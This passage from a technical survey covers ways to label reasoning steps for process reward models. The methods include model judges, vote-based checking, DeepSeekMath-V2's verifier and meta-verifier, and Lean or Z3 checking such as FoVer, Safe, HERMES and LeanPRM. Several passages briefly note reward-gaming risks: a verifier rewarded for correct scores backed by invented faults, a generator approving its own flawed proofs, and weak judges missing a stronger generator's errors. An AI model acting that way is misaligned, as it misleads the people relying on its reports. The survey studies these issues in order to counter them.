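Here $D$ is whether the answer is right, $R$ is what the model has worked out before it starts writing, $P_e$ is the model's error rate, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the model usually predicts it correctly, and the step labels nearly determine it. The bound applies to the reasoning and doesn't guarantee that the step labels written afterwards are right.

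With 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, TIPS raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of a version trained for longer reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2. SCAN, which Fan and colleagues retrained on the first model, reached only 61.7, slightly below the untrained model acting as a judge. On tasks where AI agents use tools, TIPS improved the accuracy of finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. This fits the theory, since an agent can often recover from a bad action, and step labels then predict the outcome less well.

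TIPS needs no completions, but it still doesn't ensure that the model marks a faulty step in a solution with a right answer. The model gets its reward for predicting that the answer is right, whether or not it marks the step.

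## Labelling steps with model judges

A language model can also label each step directly as correct or incorrect. Because such a model judge assesses validity, it can mark a mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer, and it can label proofs, which have no final answer to compare. The main doubt is whether it will catch the mistakes that generators make.

### A large reward model as the labeller

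In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used a model as a labeller to run experiments that would have needed too many human labels. Their large PRM, trained on PRM800K, labelled solutions for small models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. If the large PRM gave a step more than a 20% chance of being wrong, the step counted as incorrect and labelling stopped there. They set the threshold low because the large PRM was slightly biased towards labelling steps correct.

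The large PRM could also supply outcome labels, by marking a solution correct only if it found no incorrect step. This made it possible to compare three kinds of labels on the same solutions: the large PRM's step labels, its outcome labels, and labels from checking the final answer. Small reward models trained on the step labels were the best at choosing among 500 solutions, at every training set size. The large PRM's outcome labels worked better than the final-answer labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the large PRM can reject.

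This did not remove the need for human labels, because the large PRM was trained on them. The large PRM could also pass on its own errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour she moved, so the answer is 1/3. A solution that counted only one of them gave 1/6, and the large PRM missed the mistake. A small PRM trained on such labels would learn to accept the same mistake.

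### Asking a model for verdicts

Zhang and colleagues had a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge 860,000 solutions. They split each solution into numbered paragraphs and prompted the model to analyse each one in writing, in order, recalculating where it helps. At the first error, the model describes the mistake, suggests a correction, skips the remaining paragraphs and concludes "Incorrect". The last paragraph it analysed is then taken to contain the first error, and every earlier paragraph counts as correct.

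They used these labels to train a PRM with 7 billion parameters, which takes much less compute than the judge to run thousands of times during search or training. The judge had an F1 of 61.2 on ProcessBench, and the PRM scored 46.5. Some loss is unsurprising, since the PRM is a tenth of the size and scores each step without writing an analysis.

Both models were too lenient. On the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the judge accepted 90.9% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. The PRM accepted 95.4% of the sound solutions and located the first error in 22.3% of the flawed ones. A lenient judge labels many wrong steps as correct, and in this case the PRM became even more lenient than the judge.

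### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Model judges and completion-based labelling make mistakes for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues tried consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods agree on where the first error is. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions.

Keeping only the labels on which the judge and the completions agree can improve accuracy. Suppose the judge labels 60% of solutions correctly and the completions 50%, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong positions. Both methods are then right on 30% of solutions and agree on the same wrong position on 2%, so about 94% of the labels kept are correct.

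Real mistakes are less evenly spread. If a solution contains a subtle slip but still reaches the right answer, a lenient judge may miss the slip, and the completions may also reach the right answer. Both methods then label every step as correct, and the filter keeps the solution. The filter also tends to remove hard problems, because completions often fail on them even when they start from sound steps.

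A PRM trained on the surviving 40% did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the completion labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released was trained on filtered data and reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge that helped label that data. A PRM can therefore outperform its judge if something else removes enough of the judge's mistakes. On flawed solutions with right answers, the released PRM located the error in an average of 53.9% of cases, compared with 38.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

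### Comparing steps with a reference solution

A judge's task is easier when the problem comes with a full worked solution. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) gives the judge this solution as a reference and asks it to assess every step of the solution being checked in one pass. For each step, the judge identifies the relevant lines of the problem, the reference and the rest of the solution being checked. It then explains whether the step agrees with them and labels it, adding an error type where appropriate. One step may combine several lines of the reference or cover only part of one, so the prompt includes examples of such matches.

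In the fraction problem, a reference solution would contain the line $-x = -14$, which would expose the sign slip in step 5. But it would also end with $x = 14$, so the judge would probably accept step 6, even though it does not follow from step 5. If a solution takes a valid approach that the reference doesn't use, the instructions allow a step to have no match, but the judge must then assess that step without the reference.

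SPARE used 2.3 times fewer tokens than labelling by tree search. Its PRMs were trained on about 16% as many samples as the PRMs that Rizvi and colleagues compared them with on ProcessBench. The gains over an ORM were small. When each was combined with voting among 20 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the PRM reached 80.3% on GSM8K and the ORM 79.8%. On MATH500, they reached 24.1% and 23.8%. The method also works outside mathematics, where it raised accuracy on questions about spatial relations from 41.7% to 43.7%. However, it needs a worked solution to every problem, whereas labelling by completions needs only the final answer.

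### Judges that reason before each verdict

Reasoning models can be much better judges than ordinary ones. OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) scored 87.9 on the ProcessBench test, compared with 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Smaller open models were less dependable. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) that changing a few words of the instructions could shift a judge's F1 by three or four points. Some judges solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones often took 7,000 to 8,000.

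A little fine-tuning fixed most of this. Khalifa and colleagues asked the reasoning model QwQ to check solutions from PRM800K. They kept an output only if it had the right format, stayed under a length limit and matched the human label on every step. They fine-tuned several models on 1,000 of these outputs, which cover about 8,000 human step labels. Fine-tuning the largest model took four and a half hours on one A100 processor, or about $9 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

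The resulting judges, called ThinkPRM, wrote between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per solution. On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version beat an ordinary PRM built on the same model and trained on all of PRM800K by up to 8 points of F1. So having the judge write out its reasoning can replace about 99% of the human labels, at least for this kind of problem.

The remaining 1% mattered a great deal. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which checked only whether the judge's final verdict was right about the solution's answer. This filter let through 128,000 outputs instead of 65,000, but training on them gave a substantially worse judge, probably because a judge can correctly reject a solution while pointing to the wrong step.

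Because ThinkPRM writes its verdicts in sequence, marking one step incorrect makes it more likely to mark later steps incorrect too. This bias does no harm if labelling stops at the first error, but it would distort labels for long traces in which a model recovers from its mistakes.

The main drawback of model judges is that they cost more to run than an ordinary PRM, which processes each solution once and generates no text. At 3,000 tokens per solution, checking the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would take 225 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, that would cost $9,000, compared with the earlier estimates of $33,000 for completions by small models and $400,000 for human labels. Checking each solution 16 times would cost $144,000. The cost would be lower with open models and higher for long proofs.

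### Repeated checks without known answers

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) replaced both human labels and known answers with repeated checks by a model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times. A majority vote decided the label of each step. For training, they randomly picked one of the written checks that agreed with the majority on every step.

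They also tried voting only on whether the whole solution was correct, and they tried self-critique, in which the judge checks a solution, reviews its own check for missed mistakes and wrongly rejected steps, and then writes a corrected version. The table shows how well PRMs trained on the different labels did on ProcessBench.

| Source of the labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 |
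| Judge sees the known answer | 66.4 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then self-critique | 66.9 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 |

The last four results are close, so the safest conclusion is that voting works about as well as giving the judge the answer. Rahman and colleagues argue that knowing the answer can mislead a judge, which tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer and reject sound steps in those that don't.

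They also labelled 788 steps by hand without looking at the model's labels. A single check agreed with the hand labels on 76% of the steps, and the vote of 16 checks agreed on 89%. If the checks had made independent mistakes, the vote would have been right about 99% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from mistakes that the judge repeats across checks, though some may come from the human labels.

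### Reading labels from token probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* obtains labels without any written checks. The method inserts a "+" after each step that it assumes to be correct and a "−" after the assumed first error. It then reads off the probability that a language model assigns to each marker. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two markers after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

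$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

The score for the hypothesis that the solution has no error is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose a model judging the flawed fraction solution gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after each of the first four steps, 0.4 after step 5 and 0.8 after step 6. Placing the error at step 5 scores $4\log 0.95 + \log 0.6$, or about −0.72. Assuming no error scores about −1.34, so an error at step 5 is more plausible than no error.

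The method improves these judgments by scoring several solutions together. It joins the marked solutions into one text, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM built on the same model to propose error positions with a high joint score. This score can be misleadingly high when every solution gets the same label, regardless of where the errors are, so the method includes a correction.

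Training took 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on human labels for the same solutions. The average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, up from about 37 when the same model scored each solution separately, but both scores are low. Rahman and colleagues also tested that model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a judge of its own solutions. With written checks and a vote on each step, a PRM trained on its labels scored 65.1. The two projects used different training solutions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that judges benefit greatly from writing out their checks.

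Using the unsupervised PRM to pick the best of eight solutions gave 60.1% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the same PRM trained on human labels. But all ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test barely distinguishes good labels from bad ones.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The most ambitious use of model judges is for checking proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which a verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The score applies to the whole proof, but the list of faults contains much of the same information as step labels.

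Human experts provided the starting data. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, used a model to write and refine candidate proofs, and had experts score a random sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward for a response in the right format is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

Under this scheme, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 receives the full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist. Experts therefore also scored the quality of the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by an invented fault received little reward.

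The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement is hard to interpret because the meta-verifier gave the ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them. Independent ratings by experts would have been stronger evidence.

The verifier next provided the reward for a generator that writes proofs. The generator also has to assess its own proof, and its reward is

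$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures how accurate and well supported the self-assessment is. If a proof deserves 0, the generator can earn up to 0.24 by correctly describing what is wrong with it, and nothing by giving it full marks.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to label new proofs. The team first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to review, and then automated the work:

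1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that it received, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault holds up, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

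This procedure suits a lenient judge better than a majority vote does. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error. A majority of 64 analyses would almost certainly approve the proof, but the chance that all 64 miss the error is only about 0.1%. The meta-verifier is essential because more analyses also produce more false alarms. Repeating the analysis won't help with kinds of error that the verifier can't recognise.

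In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Before that, experts scored the initial proofs and the verifier's analyses, and labelled new proofs with the verifier's help. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but their main text does not give the rate of agreement. It also omits the number of proofs that experts scored, so it is unclear how much human scoring the system needed before labelling became automatic.

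The best evidence for the verifier comes from competition problems that human experts graded. The final model attempted 24 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It revised a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. The experts judged 20 of the problems fully solved, and all 20 proofs had passed every check. For the other four, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. Its judgments were therefore mostly right, but on a sample of only 24 problems.

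### Errors that judges share

The main objection to model judges is that they may share blind spots with the generator and with one another. They learn from similar text, and in DeepSeekMath-V2 a single model wrote and checked the final proofs.

Suppose five judges each make a mistake on 20% of steps. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the four extra judges add nothing. In an intermediate case, all five are wrong on the same 10% of steps and make independent mistakes on the rest. The majority is then wrong about 11% of the time, and adding more such judges cannot bring this below 10%.

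One way to measure the problem is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a text classification task, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the roughly 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models that chose between pairs of responses were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

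Neither experiment involved checking reasoning steps, and judges' errors may be less correlated in mathematics because a judge can redo the calculation. But the gap between 89% and 99% on Rahman and colleagues' hand-labelled steps suggests that shared errors matter in mathematics too, at least when all the votes come from one model.

A generator can also be a poor judge of its own work. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator had started each round of training as a copy of the verifier, so it probably had the necessary knowledge. This suggests that some errors in judgment come from how a model is trained or prompted, and that developers can reduce them without finding a different judge.

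The usual reply to the objection is that checking can be easier than solving. A model that makes a mistake while solving the fraction problem may still notice that $5x = 6x - 14$ gives $-x = -14$ when asked about that line alone. Shao and colleagues add that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, and that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. The reply is weaker for omissions, because to notice that a proof has left out a case, a judge has to work out which cases exist, and that may be the hardest part of the problem.

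### Judges weaker than the generator

*Variation in Verification* (2025) notes that developers often use strong, usually closed models as judges because they assume more capable models are better at checking. But no stronger model is available to judge the strongest generators.

A judge may still do well if it is about as strong as the generator. Rahman and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both generator and judge, and the resulting PRM scored 65.1 on ProcessBench, only 1.3 points below the result for a larger judge that knew the answers. However, ProcessBench contains solutions by other models, so this score does not show whether the PRM would catch the mistakes that Qwen tends to make and overlook.

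Judges do worse when they are clearly weaker than the model they are checking. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's solutions to olympiad problems. All three found errors more easily in the solutions by Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. As a judge, Sonnet 4 marked the great majority of steps as correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors.

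Strong judges also had trouble with unfamiliar solutions. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. A judge may therefore reject correct steps that it would not have produced itself.

If a developer used a weak judge to label a strong generator's solutions, the judge would mark most of the wrong steps "correct", and a PRM trained on those labels would learn to approve similar mistakes. The labels would also be a poor way to monitor the generator, since a fall in the share of rejected steps could mean either that the generator had become more accurate or that its mistakes had become too subtle for the judge.

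## Labelling steps with solvers and proof assistants

Solvers and proof assistants can catch errors that the model that wrote a solution would miss, but they can only check formal text. Three projects get that text in different ways. FoVer has a model write its solutions in a formal language. Safe translates each step of a solution that a model has already written in ordinary language. LeanPRM has a model write each sentence of a proof together with a matching line of Lean.

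### FoVer: training on formal solutions

FoVer, by Kamoi and colleagues, has small models solve logic and arithmetic problems in formal notation. Z3 or Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, then labels each step, and a PRM learns from the labels. The PRM is meant to score solutions written in ordinary English, but this training data contains no such solutions.

Kamoi and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a small logic problem. The premises are $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$, and the task is to decide whether $C$ follows. Suppose a model writes two steps:

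1. From $A \to B$ and $A$, it follows that $B$.
2. From $B$ and $A \to B$, it follows that $C$.

The solver checks each step using only the premises that the step cites, and looks for a case in which those premises hold and the conclusion fails. Since $A \to B$ means the same as $\lnot A \lor B$, the two formulas are

$$\text{step 1: } (\lnot A \lor B) \land A \land \lnot B, \qquad \text{step 2: } B \land (\lnot A \lor B) \land \lnot C.$$

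Step 1 is correct because no assignment satisfies its formula: $A$ would have to be true and $B$ false, which makes $\lnot A \lor B$ false. Step 2 is incorrect because any assignment with $B$ true and $C$ false satisfies its formula. $C$ does follow from the original premises, but only through $B \to C$, which step 2 doesn't cite. A check of the final answer would miss this fault, and so would a solver that received all the premises.

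The same fault appears in one published training example. A model concludes $\lnot B$ from a fact about a different predicate, $BA$, although another fact in the problem states $\lnot B$ directly. Z3 marks the step as incorrect.

Isabelle needs more preparation because it normally stops at the first error in a proof. Kamoi and colleagues run it once for each step and replace the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept those steps without proof. The label records whether the step follows if the earlier results are right, which is close to the definition of validity.

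If steps are checked one at a time, a solution could assume the conclusion, derive the conclusion from that assumption, and pass every check. Kamoi and colleagues therefore left out logic problems that need temporary assumptions, as in proofs by contradiction. They suggest handling such problems by also checking the complete solution.

The resulting dataset has 40,000 labelled steps. Half come from logic problems and half from Isabelle proofs that check answers to grade-school word problems. In both halves, 50% of the steps are wrong.

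A bad translation of a word problem does little harm here, because the PRM is given only the formal version. One training example calculates a person's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to their current age, which makes no sense as a translation of any problem about ages. A later step replaces 2010 − 2022 + 2005 with 83. Isabelle's rejection of that step is correct whatever the original problem was.

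### How well formal training carries over to English

Kamoi and colleagues compared each trained PRM with the same language model before training, which they prompted to judge steps. The table gives AUC as a percentage, and accuracy for the best-of-7 tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judging steps in ProcessBench (AUC) | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
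| Best-of-7, mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Best-of-7, logic | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Best-of-7, whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Best-of-7, schedules, shuffled objects and word sorting | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

Both models became much better at judging steps in English. The gain was just as large on olympiad-level problems, where Qwen's AUC rose from 73.6 to 84.5, although the mathematical training data covers only grade-school arithmetic. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000. These results suggest that training on the formal labels mostly helps a model apply knowledge it already has to judging steps.

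Some of the improvement may come from practice with the task. The untrained models had only instructions, and the ProcessBench comparison does not include a PRM trained on a similar number of English step labels. Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the PRM's fixed output, which is "correct" or "incorrect" whether the step is in logical notation or in English. A theorem prover that works entirely in Lean doesn't need this transfer, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the result of Lean's check on each tactic directly as a reward.

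The best-of-7 gains in mathematics were statistically significant but under two percentage points, and the gains in logic were not significant on average. A PRM can improve at judging single steps without changing which of seven solutions scores highest. The advantage also shrinks with better models. For the newer Qwen 3 4B, FoVer training raised average accuracy across five tasks from 86.5% to 87.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.2% to 91.6%.

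On the schedule, object and sorting tasks, which were unlike its training data, FoVer's Llama PRM reached 80.0%, compared with 74.0% and 77.2% for two PRMs trained on mathematics with labels from sampled completions. The tasks were also outside those two PRMs' training subject, so the comparison is weak evidence of which labels are better for mathematics.

Training on formally checked labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one problem, the task is to find the integer $x$ with $3/5 < x/7 < 7/9$. A solution reaches $4.2 < x < 245/45$ and writes the upper bound as 5.44 instead of 5.444.... The answer is 5 either way, but training lowered the PRM's score for this step from 1.00 to 0.68. Since Kamoi and colleagues score a solution by its lowest step, harmless rounding could lower a good solution's rank. A formal checker treats 5.44 and 245/45 as different numbers, so its labels don't train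 a PRM to tolerate rounding.

### Safe: translating written steps into Lean

Safe, by Liu and colleagues, checks the written solution itself. GPT-4o receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step to check, then either marks the step as needing no check or writes a Lean theorem that would support it if proved. For example, if a step transforms an inequality, the old inequality becomes the theorem's premise and the new one its conclusion. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem.

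Safe assigns each step one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. It has no "refuted" state because it doesn't try to prove the negation of a step.

Liu and colleagues counted these states for 43,652 steps written by Llama 3.1. About 71% had Lean translations that compiled, and the prover proved 81% of those. The table shows how many steps in each state came from solutions with a correct answer.

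| State | Steps | From solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 25,017 | 56.7% |
| Translated but not proved | 5,792 | 40.4% |
| No check needed | 10,049 | 43.7% |
| Translation failed | 2,794 | 48.9% |

Overall, 51% of the steps came from solutions with a right answer, so the result for a single step is weak evidence about the solution. This is partly because solutions with wrong answers also contain many valid steps. But the prover also failed on 14% of the translated steps in solutions with right answers. If these failures were independent, a solution with seven translated steps would have a 34% chance of passing every check.

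Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution because of one unproved step. A small neural network reads the sequence of states and predicts whether the final answer is right. It learned this from about 2,000 solutions to 500 problems, using only their final answers as labels. Safe then combines its score with that of an ordinary PRM:

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{Lean}}^{\,\alpha}\; s_{\text{PRM}}^{\,1-\alpha},$$

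where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the Lean checks. If either score is close to zero, the combined score is low. This is a sensible way to use unreliable checks, but it gives up the guarantee that makes Lean attractive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't provide a precise score for each step.

Choosing among five solutions that Llama 3.1 generated for each MATH500 problem, Safe picked a correct answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 50.5% for majority voting, 55.1% for the network that reads the Lean states and 58.1% for the best PRM. Combining a PRM with an ORM, without Lean checks, gave 59.6%. Across four generators, Safe beat the best such combination by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining two different scores, with the Lean checks adding a little more.

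Translation was a major source of error. GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, rated 18.6% of the compiled statements as a poor match for the written step. One of the examples in Safe's own translation prompt is also wrong. The written step substitutes $x = 2$ into $ax + 3 = x - 5$ and gets $a = -3$. The Lean version substitutes $x = 3$, which would give $a = -5/3$, so the Lean statement is false although the written step is right.

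Safe also needs about one translation attempt and seven proof attempts per step, and each attempt requires a model call. Liu and colleagues found that with a limit of eight proof attempts, Safe averages under three and still proves over 80% of the statements. They still consider the amount of computation an obstacle to using Safe as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a generator writes far more solutions.

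### Lean checks while a model is still reasoning

Safe checks steps only after a solution is finished. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model request a Lean check while it is still working. One model translates the step into Lean, and the statement is usable only if it compiles and its translation back into English matches the original. A prover then tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The solving model receives the result (proved, refuted or unresolved) and can change its approach before it builds on a mistake.

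Results that HERMES has already proved become premises for later checks, which keeps most false steps out of them.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the solver, HERMES solved 70% of the 2025 AIME competition problems in one attempt. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 50%, and an updated version of Safe, which chose among five solutions, solved 60%. There are only 30 problems, so HERMES solved six more than ordinary reasoning and three more than Safe. The solver ran without its extended reasoning mode and with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which probably left more mistakes for Lean to catch.

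Repeating the translation improved accuracy more than repeating the proof attempt. On a set of hard applied problems, an earlier DeepSeek model reached 30.3% accuracy with four translation attempts and four proof attempts per statement. Reducing only the translation attempts to one lowered accuracy to 16.6%, while reducing only the proof attempts to one lowered it to 23.7%.

Human experts judged 86% of the translations they checked to be faithful for MATH problems and 80% for AIME problems. Geometry was a particular weakness, accounting for 30 of 100 steps that HERMES could neither prove nor refute but only 7 of 100 successful ones. Ospanov and colleagues connect this to Mathlib, which has about 5,800 entries on geometry and more than 56,000 on algebra. Using such checks as training labels and dropping the unresolved steps would leave little geometry in the data.

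### LeanPRM: a line of Lean for every sentence

LeanPRM, released by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues in October 2026, starts from about 17,800 theorems already stated formally in Lean, mostly from competition mathematics. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof of each one in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence in ordinary mathematical English with the line of Lean that carries it out, so LeanPRM doesn't have to translate a finished solution.

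The English sentences must form a complete proof by themselves, without mentioning Lean. The instructions also tell the model not to hide the main argument behind a powerful automated tactic. Otherwise Lean could fill a gap in the English proof, and the label would rate that proof too highly.

The model writes the proof in one pass, without feedback from Lean. With feedback, it would repair its mistakes or give up, and the dataset would lose the errors it is meant to capture. The model always tries to prove the theorem and is never told to make mistakes, so its errors are natural. Many of the theorems are hard enough that it often fails.

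Lean then compiles the proof. Since each sentence has its own line of Lean, an error message points to one sentence. A second model call reads the theorem, the proof and Lean's output, and sorts the proof into one of four groups:

- If the proof compiles and the English matches the Lean, every step counts as correct.
- If the mathematics is wrong, unjustified or incomplete, the model names the first faulty step and the type of error. That step and all later ones count as incorrect.
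- If the mathematics is sound but the Lean has a surface mistake, such as a missing bracket or an outdated name, the model gets one attempt to fix it. The proof stays only if it then compiles.
- If the theorem makes no sense, the output is malformed, or the English and the Lean describe different arguments, the project discards the proof.

This procedure labelled 13,940 proofs. Filters then removed duplicates, empty proofs and proofs whose English wording reveals the label, for example by describing a faulty step as "unjustified". The wording filter removed only 2.3% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 55.2% of those from an earlier procedure that did not keep the writer blind in the same way. This difference supports the decision to withhold feedback.

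A further filter, prompted by the audits described below, left 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 are correct and 4,264 are incorrect. Together they have 152,005 step labels, none of which came from a human annotator.

Of the two main sources of theorems, NuminaMath is much harder than Lean-Workbook. NuminaMath supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs, and Lean-Workbook 75% of the correct ones, so a PRM could do well by recognising the source instead of checking the proof. To prevent this, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeat the rarer kind of proof within each source until correct and incorrect proofs are equally common. As a result, each of the fewer than 300 incorrect proofs from Lean-Workbook appears roughly 17 times, and a model trains on little variety in how proofs of the easier theorems go wrong.

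### How many of the Lean labels are right

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited the labels with Claude Opus 5, without showing it the labels. In the first audit, it read 100 proofs from the dataset as it stood before the final filter and named the first incorrect step, if any. It gave a usable answer for 99. It found an error in only 1 of the 52 proofs that LeanPRM had labelled correct. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in 20.

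In a second audit, the auditor looked for the source of the disagreement by judging steps that LeanPRM had marked as the first error in a proof, 30 from each of six error types. Four types describe problems with the formal version, and two describe mistakes in the mathematics.

| Type of first error | Steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs before the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
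| Formal: theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Formal: automated tactic misused | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Mathematical: invalid bound in an inequality | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

Between 77% and 93% of the steps in the formal classes were sound. One proof, for example, had to show that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. It correctly used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the line of Lean referred to it in a form that the installed version of Mathlib didn't accept. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first error belonged to a formal class, over a third of the incorrect proofs.

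Even after filtering, the auditor found that 13 of the 30 steps it checked in each of two mathematical classes were sound, or 43%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that in most of these cases the Lean line failed for formal reasons and the second model misclassified the failure as a mathematical error. If the same rate held for all six mathematical classes, about 1,850 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs would have their first error marked in the wrong place. This estimate is rough because the auditor checked only 30 steps in each of the two classes and none in the other four. The auditor also belongs to the same family of models as the writers, so it may have missed some of their mistakes.

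One of the published examples shows how such a label can arise. The theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25, four have a product that is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 25, and each has an even or odd exponent in each number, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. Step 5 is the claim that $n$ such numbers contain at least $(n - 512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns. While more than 512 numbers remain, two must match, so one can set that pair aside and repeat.

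Lean rejected the line for step 5, and the step is labelled an unjustified assumption. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree that the written argument doesn't justify the count, but the argument is a standard one and appears to be complete. The gap seems to be in step 6, which counts the square roots of the pairs' products as though no two pairs could have the same root. The Lean version of step 5 already counts roots instead of pairs, which may be why it failed. So a sentence and its formal version can differ in meaning even when a model writes them together.

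Another strict rule labels the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect. In one example, that step is "Let $S$ denote the sum of all the $a_i$", a definition that cannot be false. The label indicates to a PRM that the proof is incomplete, but taken literally it marks the definition as a mistake.

In LeanPRM, Lean therefore tends to reject sound steps, whereas most model judges tend to approve faulty ones. Lean's approvals are reliable, apart from rare errors such as a training proof that counts as correct although its Lean version contains an explicit `sorry`. Its rejections depend heavily on the model that classifies them, so Lean and a model judge together produce the "incorrect" labels. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) explicitly divides the work in a similar way between Z3, which rejects the steps it can show to be bad, and a model judge, which grades the rest.

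### What a verifier learns from these labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the labels to train Qwen3-4B as a verifier that reasons in writing and then labels each step. It reads only the English proof. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a proof that contains an error is

$$r = 0.7\, R_c R_i + 0.3\, \mathbb{1}[\text{overall verdict is right}],$$

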